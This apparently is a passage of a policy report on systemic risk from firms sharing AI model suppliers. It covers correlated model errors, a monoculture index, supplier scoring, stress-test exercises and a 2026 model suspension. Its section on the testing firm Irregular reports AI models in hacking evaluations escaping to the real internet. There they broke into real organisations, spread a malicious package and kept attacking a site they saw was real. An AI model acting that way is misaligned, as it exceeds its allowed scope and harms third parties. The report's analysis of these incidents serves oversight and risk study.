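- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on each is better, on average, than the second choice on the same list.
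- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer regardless of what the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their human evaluators.

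A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Ranking errors follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent. If each firm uses its own human evaluator, its hire is worth 2.241 on average. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, it gets 2.277, so it has good reason to switch. Once both have switched, each gets 2.236, less than they started with, but a firm that went back on its own would get only 2.229.

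The loss in this example is about a quarter of one percent, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first in 61 percent of cases. So the theorem proves that harm is possible, but not that it is large or common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare can fall in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

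Raghavan has since become more cautious about the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the quick analogy with farming and doubt that monoculture raises the chance of "systemic exclusion", in which every employer or lender turns the same person away.

These objections are good reasons not to treat a shared model as harmful in itself. They are weaker reasons for a stability board to ignore one, because they mostly concern how well decisions turn out on average and for individual applicants. In the three-supplier example, the average was the same as with separate systems, and all the danger was in the rare year when supplier A failed.

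### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different developers protects firms against wrong answers only if the developers' models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two models that are both right will agree anyway. They counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

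In the smaller collection of models, where every question had three wrong answers, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. In the larger collection, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for these similarities. If that pattern holds, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

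In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A firm using one to check the other would have had almost no protection against wrong answers, though it might have been safe from an outage.

But random choice is too weak a baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that two independent models might both choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to allow for this. They gave 38 models the questions from ten sets of tests, five times each, and compared all 703 pairs. For each pair, they used the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers to estimate how much agreement to expect.

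On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models scored about 0.14 on average, whether their answers to ordinary open-ended questions were similar or different in meaning. So a buyer cannot find an independent second model just by choosing one whose answers seem different.

Tieman and Markou found a somewhat better guide by compressing the text of the models' answers. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program can store their answers in less space together than separately. After correcting for which characters the models used, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar scored about half that, 0.086. But the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after they allowed for ability and meaning. They didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

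Their correction is less suitable for a stability board than for someone comparing two models. If nearly every model on the market gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a board, the correction treats much of that agreement as expected and removes it. The corrected score therefore understates how much models across the market have in common, even though the comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike two particular models are.

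The figures for forecasts are much higher but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar architectures, and similar habits learned from training on human ratings. But when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. Some outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. A board would therefore need to compare these figures with those for independent human forecasters before attributing the correlations to the models' shared origins.

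To study how shared errors could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 firms used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

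Using different models therefore helped a great deal, though less than full independence would have. But the 20 percent figure does not measure harm, because some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, and even twenty perfect recruiters would all reject the same 75 percent.

None of these experiments measured failures in everyday use. A bank's model handles the bank's own cases, with instructions and tools that could make it more or less like other banks' models. A board could get more relevant figures by giving the same 1,000 disputed payments to each supplier's model, set up as banks use it. Suppose two models each get 50 cases wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would share only two or three, and the second model would catch about 95 percent of the first one's errors. If they shared 20 and gave the same wrong answer each time, the second model would catch 60 percent.

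### The AI Monoculture Index

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (not the European report of the same title), propose a single number for tracking such risks in financial markets. Their AI Monoculture Index is the product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

index = adoption × signal correlation × feedback

Adoption, put at 0.70, is the share of institutional investors that trade on AI predictions. Signal correlation, put at 0.60, is how much of the error in those predictions is common to all the AI systems. If a thousand funds make separate errors, their mistaken purchases and sales largely cancel out, but a common error doesn't cancel because all the funds buy or sell together.

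Feedback, at 0.28, is a second-round effect, the extent to which a wrong price changes the real value of the thing being priced. For example, if AI systems wrongly mark down a company's shares, lenders may charge the company more to borrow, which lowers its real value. When developers retrain the systems on the new prices, the original mistake looks correct.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.12. Meng and Chen multiply rather than add because, in their model, all three are necessary. Without feedback, for instance, common errors make prices more volatile but do not make a crash self-reinforcing.

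The index leaves out price impact, meaning how far a given order moves the price. In the model behind the index, price impact also affects how much AI worsens extreme losses. Meng and Chen divide the product of the three factors by price impact to get a number *r*, and extreme losses then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). They estimate *r* at between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. An index of 0.12 is compatible with both ends of that range, so a supervisor who watched only the index could not tell whether AI makes extreme losses 18 or 54 percent larger.

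The formula also seems to conflict with Meng and Chen's description of the market. They describe AI adoption as draining market depth, which normally means that each order moves the price further. Yet in their equations, adoption reduces price impact, and lower price impact makes the losses worse.

The evidence for the three values is indirect. The main source is Form 13F, on which large American investment managers report their shareholdings every quarter. The form doesn't record whether a manager uses AI, so Meng and Chen infer adoption from the trend towards similar portfolios. They infer signal correlation from managers' returns, which differed from each other by 36 percent less among those they classify as AI users than among the rest. In their model, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 (the square of 0.60 is 0.36). Both estimates could therefore be too high if funds have become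 more alike for reasons unrelated to AI.

The average similarity between funds' portfolios rose slightly, from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where identical portfolios score 1. Meng and Chen tested other explanations, such as index investing and the growth of the largest companies, but call their evidence of causation only suggestive. The comparison ends in 2022, before most investment firms could have used today's language models.

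They consider feedback the least certain of the three factors. They estimated it from how long share prices differed from the values implied by analysts' forecasts, but prices can also differ from those values while investors are learning something new.

The index would need changes before it could be used in other sectors. Hospitals have no market price that a scheduling error could distort, so the feedback factor, and therefore the index, would be zero even if every hospital used the same model. A board could replace that factor with another second-round effect, such as the extra patients sent to hospitals that are still operating when others stop, but it would need new data to estimate the size of that effect.

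### Scoring a model supplier like a bank

The Basel Committee instead identifies systemically important banks by scoring each large bank in five equally weighted categories. In each category, the score is roughly the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, expressed in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 2 percent of the total in every category would score 200. Banks that score 130 or more go on the list of global systemically important banks, and supervisors can add others by judgement.

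| Category | What it measures for a bank | Possible equivalent for a model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including loans and other assets | Amount of work that customers run on its models |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | Other AI products built on its models |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, and similar services | Essential services that could not switch within a week |
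| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Tools, permissions and versions that make a failure hard to trace |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | Customers in other countries |

These categories cover much that the concentration index leaves out. Suppose again that supplier A serves sixty design studios in many countries and supplier B serves thirty hospitals in one country. The figures below are invented.

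| Share of the total | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Interconnectedness | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Substitutability | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Complexity | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 44% | 44% | 12% |

A and B both score 4,400 basis points, although a failure at A would delay some brochures and a failure at B would stop operations. The Basel Committee's actual rules would lower B's score, because they cap substitutability at 500 basis points. B's 90 percent would count as only 5 percent, and its average would fall from 44 to 27 percent. The cap keeps one category from dominating a bank's total score. An AI board would probably want instead to treat any supplier as important if essential services could not replace it quickly.

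Relative scores also don't measure growth in total dependence. If every firm doubled its use of AI and suppliers' shares of that use stayed the same, the scores would not change, even though a failure would do more damage. The board would therefore also need absolute figures, such as the number of hospitals that could not operate for two days without a given model.

The information would be much harder to collect than for banks, whose accounts already contain most of what the Basel Committee needs. There is no accounting standard for counting a model supplier's customers who couldn't switch to another supplier. A scoring system can also miss a supplier because nobody thought to include its kind of business. In the summer of 2026, for example, the shared supplier was a company that tests models.

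### One testing supplier and four laboratories

Irregular is an Israeli company, founded in 2023, that builds imitation computer networks where AI developers can safely test how well their models hack. It has about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a closed environment and should do whatever it takes to break into a fictional target. In some tests, the environment wasn't closed, and the models reached the real internet.

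| Laboratory | When the public learned | What the models broke into | Evidence that Irregular was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic cited a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A website with the same name as a fictional target | OpenAI cited a faulty setting on Irregular's platform |
| Meta | Early August | Another organisation's system | Meta said it had heard of the breach from Irregular |
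| Google | September | Outside systems | Irregular included Google's case in the same issue |

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were separate incidents, and counting them as Irregular cases would overstate how much one supplier contributed.

The evidence for a common cause is fairly strong. In August, Irregular described the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By 19 September, it had said the same about Google's case (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts both fit this description. Irregular has some interest in calling the breaches one issue, since a single faulty setting sounds less serious than a series of failures, but the laboratories had no obvious reason to support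 a false explanation.

The faulty setting was not enough to cause a breach, however. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found break-ins in only six, or about one in 23,500, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says the company made the error and the models then made it worse by acting in unexpected ways.

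In one of Anthropic's cases, as in OpenAI's, a model also attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. In all four Anthropic runs where this happened, the model came across evidence that the website was real and carried on. This could mean that models from different laboratories share a tendency to rely on what a tester tells them over what they see. But the two laboratories may have used the same exercise, with the same badly chosen name, in which case the similarity would show little about the models.

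In Anthropic's other two cases, one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. Another could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one. The incidents were therefore correlated in their cause but not in their timing or course. A weakness the laboratories shared led to separate accidents over several months, whereas a cloud company's failure takes down its customers at the same time.

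A concentration index for the model market would have given no warning, because it would have counted Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as four competing suppliers. A Basel-style assessment would have scored Irregular close to zero for size, but higher for interconnectedness, because at least four of the leading laboratories were its customers, and for substitutability, because few organisations can do this work. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, quotes an AI executive who names only METR and Apollo Research as having similar expertise.

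Irregular told the four laboratories about the problem in late July, but they disclosed it separately, over seven weeks. Someone relying on public statements would have counted one affected laboratory at the end of July, three in mid-August and four in September. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, and its report of 14 August gave no total, so the true number may be higher than four.

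## Writing and running a shared stress scenario

A list of which firms depend on which suppliers shows how many firms a failure would affect, but not what those firms would do next. Suppose a government order cuts off supplier A, which serves 60 of 100 firms, for two weeks. Thirty of its customers have no fallback and stop work. The other thirty plan to switch to supplier B.

A supervisor who tests the firms one at a time passes all 30, because B could easily take on one more customer, and counts only 30 other firms as down. But B has room for only 20. Someone who added up the plans and asked B about its capacity would find that B could not take ten of them, so 40 firms would be down. Each firm's plan would have worked on its own, as with the ten banks that sold bonds in the same week.

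To find those ten firms, a board would have to give all the customers, and the suppliers they plan to turn to, the same sequence of events and then compare their answers. Financial authorities have long tested banks against common scenarios, but they have rarely checked whether different kinds of firm would react in compatible ways. In 2024 the Bank of England finished what it describes as the world's first exercise to do this.

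### The Bank of England's system-wide scenario

The Bank of England (2024) ran its "system-wide exploratory scenario" from June 2023 to November 2024. It started from a weakness exposed at the start of the pandemic in 2020, and again in Britain in 2022, when investors outside banking needed cash quickly and sold so many assets that important markets came under severe strain. The Bank therefore concentrated on the markets for British government bonds (gilts) and sterling corporate bonds, along with the loans and derivatives connected to them.

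About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. They accounted for over 60 percent of trading in gilts and included both the firms that would need cash in a crisis and the banks they would ask for it. An AI exercise that included supplier A's customers but not supplier B would have only half the information it needed.

The Bank then wrote the narrative, in which geopolitical tensions suddenly escalate and markets fall for ten working days. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults, several countries are downgraded by one notch, and sovereign wealth funds announce that they will hold less government debt. The story ends with a recession looming and nothing resolved. That matters because firms are likely to act more cautiously when they don't know how long a crisis will last.

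The Bank also supplied daily figures for about 40 variables, because firms given only a narrative could each have imagined a different crisis. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the 2022 episode. The extra yield that investors demand for holding corporate bonds rose by 1.30 points, roughly as much as in 2020. Combining two shocks that had previously happened separately made the scenario severe but plausible.

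AI has fewer precedents of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to the Fortune 500 companies alone. A scenario writer could describe a failure as widespread as this one that lasts as long as the longest suspension of an AI model so far.

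In the first round, firms calculated their losses and the cash they would need each day, then explained what they would do and why. Banks also reported how they would treat firms that asked them for money. The Bank questioned firms about their answers, compared the results with its own model, and scaled them up to allow for firms that hadn't taken part.

Firms outside banking faced about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral. Many expected to raise cash through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. The banks could have lent more but mostly didn't intend to, and some might not even have renewed existing loans. The would-be borrowers had made the same mistake as the firms counting on supplier B. A tester should therefore ask B how many customers it would accept as well as how many it could serve, because B might turn newcomers away to protect the customers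 it already had.

Before the second round, the Bank told firms what it had found and made the scenario worse to reflect their reactions. Corporate bond prices fell further, and repo and the derivatives firms use to protect themselves became harder to get. Firms then reconsidered their plans. The gilt market coped, though further sales would soon have left banks unwilling to buy more. The corporate bond market suddenly ran short of buyers.

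Some of the corporate bond sales came, unexpectedly, from pension schemes. After 2022, regulators had required certain funds that hold gilts with borrowed money to keep larger safety buffers. In the exercise, the funds used their buffers, then asked the pension schemes that owned the funds for more money to rebuild them. The schemes sold corporate bonds to raise that money. The buffers had made the gilt market safer but moved some of the pressure to the corporate bond market, which a test of the funds alone would have missed.

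The Bank published the scenario, the list of participants and six conclusions, without grading any firm. It warned against reading the figures as a forecast. Firms had reported how they expected to act, which may differ from how they would act in a panic, and larger firms were overrepresented. The firms' balance sheets dated from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. Hedge funds became large borrowers during 2024, so some of the data was out of date before the Bank published its conclusions.

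This would be a bigger problem for an AI board, because firms can change models in much less than 17 months. The board could shorten the exercise by keeping a permanent record of firms' fallback plans and suppliers' spare capacity, and asking firms and suppliers only for changes. The Bank similarly plans to update its findings periodically, using its own models and regular conversations with firms.

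### Firm-level tests and reverse tests

Most stress tests serve a different purpose. *BoE's approach to stress testing the UK banking system* separates capital tests for lenders from exploratory scenarios, which the Bank of England uses to study a wider range of risks, such as climate change. In a capital test, lenders face the same downturn, but each can pass or fail on its own.

Firm-level tests are still necessary because they can show whether a fallback works. The Bank of England's system-wide exercise relied on what firms said they would do. In the supplier example, some of the thirty firms planning to switch to B may never have tried it. If five of them found their software didn't work with B's model, they would be down too, but their places would go to five of the ten firms that B had turned away, so the total would still be 40. A board would need firm-level tests to learn which firms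 could switch, and a shared test to learn how many could do it at once.

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes. Bank supervisors commonly ask banks to do this for their own collapse. In the supplier example, the board might start with 50 firms down at once and ask how that could happen. If A is cut off and B has no more than 30 places, the number of firms down is 60 minus the number of places at B. With B's 20 places, 40 firms would be down, and with only 10 places, 50 would be.

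The board would then look for anything that could halve B's spare capacity, such as a chip shortage or a surge in demand from B's existing customers. It should also look for causes that don't begin with A, such as the failure of a cloud company that both suppliers use. This helps correct a weakness of ordinary scenarios, which tend to begin with a cause their writers have already thought of. But a reverse test doesn't show how likely each cause is, and some may be far-fetched.

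### AI exercises up to November 2026

The available evidence suggests that the most widely reported AI stress test was not about AI. In June 2026, The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) stated that the European Central Bank (ECB) had put 109 banks through a severe "AI-powered" cyberattack. A month earlier, Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) had reported that the ECB launched the test in April.

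The test of 109 banks ran from January to 26 July 2024, and the ECB's announcement of the results doesn't mention AI (ECB, 2024). When the ECB wrote to banks about AI-enabled threats in July 2026, it referred to "the 2024 cyber-resilience stress test" (ECB, 2026). The press accounts probably described this older test in terms of the newer concern about AI.

In the ECB's scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Supervisors also visited 28 of the banks, which had to carry out an actual recovery test and prove that it had worked. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them.

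The scenario starts after the attackers have succeeded, so a bank that can rebuild its databases is better prepared whether or not they used AI. But according to the ESRB, advanced AI also makes it more likely that attackers will hit many institutions at once, and can cut the time between the first use of a weakness and its widespread use from weeks to hours. The ECB assessed each bank's recovery and gave each bank its own feedback. If dozens of banks needed the same repair specialists in the same week, their recovery plans could be as incompatible as the plans to switch to supplier B.

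The ESRB's own scenarios, in the paper of July 2026, are about AI but are not stress tests. The paper has three short narratives, in order of severity:

- **Loss of trust in smaller institutions.** Criminals use AI to rob small banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Most banks survive, but customers move their deposits to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the smaller banks.
- **Espionage.** Intelligence services use AI models unavailable in the EU to enter most large European banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice oddities but dismiss them as noise. Nothing stops working, but foreign competitors learn the banks' plans.
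- **Disruption of core infrastructure.** A state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information to cause alarm. It also leaks the AI model it used, so that criminals and activists join in.

The ESRB does not estimate how likely any of these are and offers them as material for discussion. They are useful for this, partly because the first and last include second-round effects, which scenario writers easily overlook. But a bank could not calculate a loss from them. To test itself against the first one, it would need a specific assumption, such as customers withdrawing 15 percent of deposits over five days.

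All three narratives also begin with an attacker, and none with a bank losing a model its work depends on, although the same paper warns that Europeans cannot count on continued access to American models. The omission is understandable in a paper about cyber risk, but the scenario closest to a real event of June 2026 still has to be written.

In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for stress tests specific to AI. The Bank of England now plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank will look at how individual institutions and the whole sector respond and restore their services. Cyber risk was an obvious subject, since 88 percent of firms that answered a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expected the hacking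 abilities of frontier models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

The FCA has put more of the work on firms. It told the committee in October 2026 that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Six days later, its data and information chief, Jessica Rusu, said that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Firms should do this anyway, but thirty firms could follow the advice and all choose supplier B.

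The Bank of England advised firms to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software after outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. A second provider protects a firm only if it still has spare capacity when the first one fails.

By the end of November 2026, the Bank had announced its AI stress test but not run it. It had also scheduled a December exercise on simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI, which examines how the authorities would coordinate rather than how firms would cope.

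| Exercise | Date | What goes wrong | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB cyber test | January–July 2024 | Each bank loses its core databases | None mentioned |
| Bank of England's private markets scenario | December 2025 to 2027 | A severe global recession | AI companies lose value |
| ESRB narratives | July 2026 | Theft, espionage or sabotage | The attackers' tool |
| British financial industry's simulation | October 2026 | A global cloud provider fails | None reported |
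| British authorities' exercise | Due December 2026 | Several cyber incidents at once | Frontier AI is involved |
| Bank of England's cyber and resilience test | 2027 | Disruption to financial services | Frontier AI scenario |

As the table shows, "AI stress test" can refer to very different things. The private markets scenario is the Bank's second system-wide exercise. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches the scenario phase of the private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), the Bank sent participants the details in June 2026, and the scenario covers five years of recession. AI valuations fall and the technology's development stalls. That would hurt AI companies' lenders and shareholders, but a firm that only used their models might notice nothing.

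The Bank of England's next system-wide exercise could examine the effects of AI use in finance. Officials worry that AI trading agents will react to a shock in similar ways and sell together. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal, cites one person familiar with the discussions who said that AI turmoil was one option and another who said that the Bank had not decided anything.

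The October simulation, which an industry group for operational resilience ran across the financial sector, comes closest to the cut-off of supplier A. Many AI models run on the large clouds, so the exercise could be repeated with a model supplier in place of the cloud provider and with that supplier's rivals taking part.

Canada has discussed systemic AI risk but has not run a stress test. On 29 October 2025, its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) and three other bodies brought together more than 50 experts, and OSFI's *FIFAI II* reports their views. In a poll that allowed two answers, 44 percent named the influence of autonomous AI on markets as a significant contributor to systemic risk, and 32 percent named concentration among suppliers. Such a poll can help an authority choose a vulnerability to test, but it measures only the participants' concerns.

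The participants wanted firms to test their plans for losing a supplier against a range of severe scenarios. They also wanted stress tests that include the wider economic effects of AI, such as borrowers losing their jobs. They disagreed about whether trading models would make markets more volatile. Some said that Canadian institutions had built their own models and were therefore less likely to trade in the same direction at once. A shared test could check this by running every firm's model through the same simulated morning of market stress and comparing the orders the models place.

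### The cut-off across three sectors

All of these exercises stay within finance, and the supplier example becomes harder outside it. Suppose A's 60 customers are hospitals, payment companies and delivery companies. The board's narrative might begin with the government order arriving on a Friday evening. By Monday, B has announced that it will take only 20 new customers, and nobody knows when A will return. Each customer reports how long it could work without a model, what it would do each day, and whom it would call for help.

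In the first round, 40 firms are down whatever B does. Which firms they are depends on whom B serves first.

| | Customers of A | No fallback | Plan to switch to B | Down if B serves hospitals last | Down if B serves hospitals first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 20 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Payment companies | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Delivery companies | 25 | 17 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

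Without a rule, the hospitals could easily come last. A delivery company can sign a contract in an afternoon, but a public hospital may need to follow purchasing rules and get approval to share patients' data.

The board then tells everyone the results and asks again. Suppose hospitals did come last. Of the ten that B turned away, four find they can postpone routine operations and schedule the rest by hand. But six clinics that have always used B, and whose models still work, now report that they will run out of medicines because their delivery companies are down. The total rises from 40 to 42. Neither a list of A's customers nor the first round of the test would have included those six clinics.

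The numbers are invented, and a real exercise would have many more steps like these. The board would probably stop after two rounds, as the Bank of England did, because firms' answers become more speculative as the scenario moves further from their experience.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a real cut-off of this kind. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, but the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

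Customers had no time to prepare for the suspension. The programmer Simon Willison logged a successful request, and his next one returned an error, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The suspension also affected people who had bought access through other companies. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many models, cut off Fable 5 for all its users and said it didn't know if or when the model would return.

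*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July. American Companies' *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic Claude* says the suspension lasted 18 days, which matches the time from the order to the announcement on 30 June that the government had lifted it.

The evidence of how users coped is thin and anecdotal. According to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sessions in progress ended in errors, while new requests went to older Anthropic models such as Opus 4.8. This suggests that the shutdown irritated many users that evening but was bearable over the next few weeks. But there is little evidence of how it affected firms whose software worked properly only with the newer model, and there are no reliable figures for lost work.

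Users also had trouble finding out how long the suspension would last. On 22 June, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) advised businesses to plan for a continued absence and keep a fallback, and retracted its earlier report that the model had returned by 18 June. A firm that believed the earlier report might have postponed switching. The board could include a similar false report in a stress scenario, just as the Bank of England left its participants uncertain about what would follow the ten days.

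The suspension was much milder than the cut-off of supplier A. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public only days before, so few firms could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models continued to work, so customers could return to one they had used the week before instead of competing for places at another company.

So the episode is good evidence that the trigger in the supplier example is realistic, since an order can arrive without warning, affect every customer at once and last for an unknown time. But the episode isn't evidence that firms could manage without a model they had used for a year, or without all of one supplier's models.

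It also suggests a more severe scenario. The ESRB considers it plausible that governments will extend export restrictions on advanced AI. If A and B were both American and the 100 firms were European, one order could cut off A's 60 customers and B's 30. Customers could not switch from one to the other, and up to 90 firms would be down. A firm choosing a fallback should therefore check which government could block access to it.

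### Counting losses and getting answers outside finance

Banks report losses in money and compare them with their capital, so an authority can add up the results and see which banks are in trouble. The three sectors in the supplier example have no such common unit. Both ways of allocating B's twenty places leave 40 firms without a model, but these include 18 hospitals under one allocation and eight under the other.

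A board could report the disruption to each service separately, for example as the number of patients whose operations are more than a week late, the value of payments more than a day late, and the number of parcels not delivered. This would be simpler than converting everything into money, because the board would then have to put a price on a postponed operation, and people would argue about the price instead of the result. Officials in each sector could set in advance the point at which the disruption becomes intolerable. The board would then know which limits had been broken without having to weigh late operations against undelivered parcels.

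Also, no single supervisor can question everyone. The Bank of England ran its system-wide exercise with the financial conduct and pensions regulators, which between them already dealt with most of the participants. Testing the supplier example would require health, transport and financial authorities, probably in several countries, to send the same questions and use the same dates.

The exercise would need supplier B most of all, because the whole difference between 30 firms being down and 40 comes from B's answer about its capacity, which none of A's customers could have given. Since most AI suppliers are outside financial supervision, B could usually refuse to reveal its spare capacity, or exaggerate it to attract customers who want a reliable fallback.

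Participants in the Canadian workshop recommended Britain's regime for critical third parties, which sets standards for suppliers that matter greatly to finance. A financial authority with such powers could ask B how many banks it could take on. But hospitals and delivery companies would be competing for the same capacity, so B's answer would be too high unless it counted them too.

### Publishing a scenario without helping attackers

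The Bank of England could publish its scenario in detail because reading it doesn't help anyone push up gilt yields. A scenario about AI systems might be easier to copy. If the board explained how an attacker could disable A, or revealed that B had only twenty places, it would show attackers what to target first and what to target next. A reverse stress test is especially sensitive because it produces a list of ways to cause a disaster.

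Even recommending a remedy can reveal a weakness. The ESRB warns that attackers can study a newly released software fix to find the flaw it corrects, then attack organisations that haven't installed it. A board that urged hospitals to stop using a particular connection between A's model and their records would create the same problem for every hospital still using it.

The ECB's test suggests a partial solution. It assumed that all preventive measures had failed and described only the damage, so banks could prepare without anyone writing down how to break into them. In the supplier example, A's customers likewise have to respond to the loss of the model, and most of their response would be the same after a cyberattack, a bankruptcy or a government order. Such a scenario is safer to distribute and covers several causes, but it cannot test whether firms would have noticed or stopped an attack.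 The Bank of England tests that separately through its CBEST programme, which it is updating to reflect what attackers can now do.

The results need similar care. The board could publish the general story, its method and the totals for each sector. It could give each firm its own results and tell only the relevant authorities about B's capacity. Naming the firms that did badly could also harm them even if no one attacked them. In the ESRB's mildest narrative, customers leave small banks because they fear a cyberattack. Patients might avoid a hospital for the same reason.

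Secrecy has drawbacks too. Outside researchers could not check whether the board had made the scenario too easy, and firms that hadn't taken part would learn less from it. The board could release more detail once firms had fixed the problems, but some of the most useful findings, such as how few places B has, may remain sensitive for years.

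## Estimating likelihood and the reliability of stress tests

The exercise with supplier A shows that 40 of 100 firms would be down if a government order cut A off for two weeks, but not whether to expect such a loss once in five years or once in five hundred. A hospital that runs on A's model needs at least a rough estimate of that likelihood to decide whether to buy a standby contract with another supplier. If losing the model for two weeks would cost the hospital 10 million euros, and a contract for 200,000 euros a year would prevent the loss, the contract is worth buying only if the yearly chance of losing A is above 2 percent.

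Researchers have proposed two main ways to estimate such chances for AI. One breaks a scenario into steps and puts a number on each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how causes influence one another, and revises the numbers as evidence arrives. Both groups focused on deliberate misuse, especially cyberattacks, so the example below is an attack on supplier A.

### A chain of three probabilities

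*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues for the chance of harm. It multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists by the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and by the chance that the misuse causes harm.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that criminals will this year get hold of a model that can break into A's systems. If they do, there is a 20 percent chance that they will use it against A. If they attack, there is a 10 percent chance that A will be offline for two weeks. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so the hospital should not buy the contract.

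Doubling any of the three figures doubles the result, so the hospital can't tell from the best guesses alone which step most needs further study. It also needs to know how uncertain each figure is.

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Result if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
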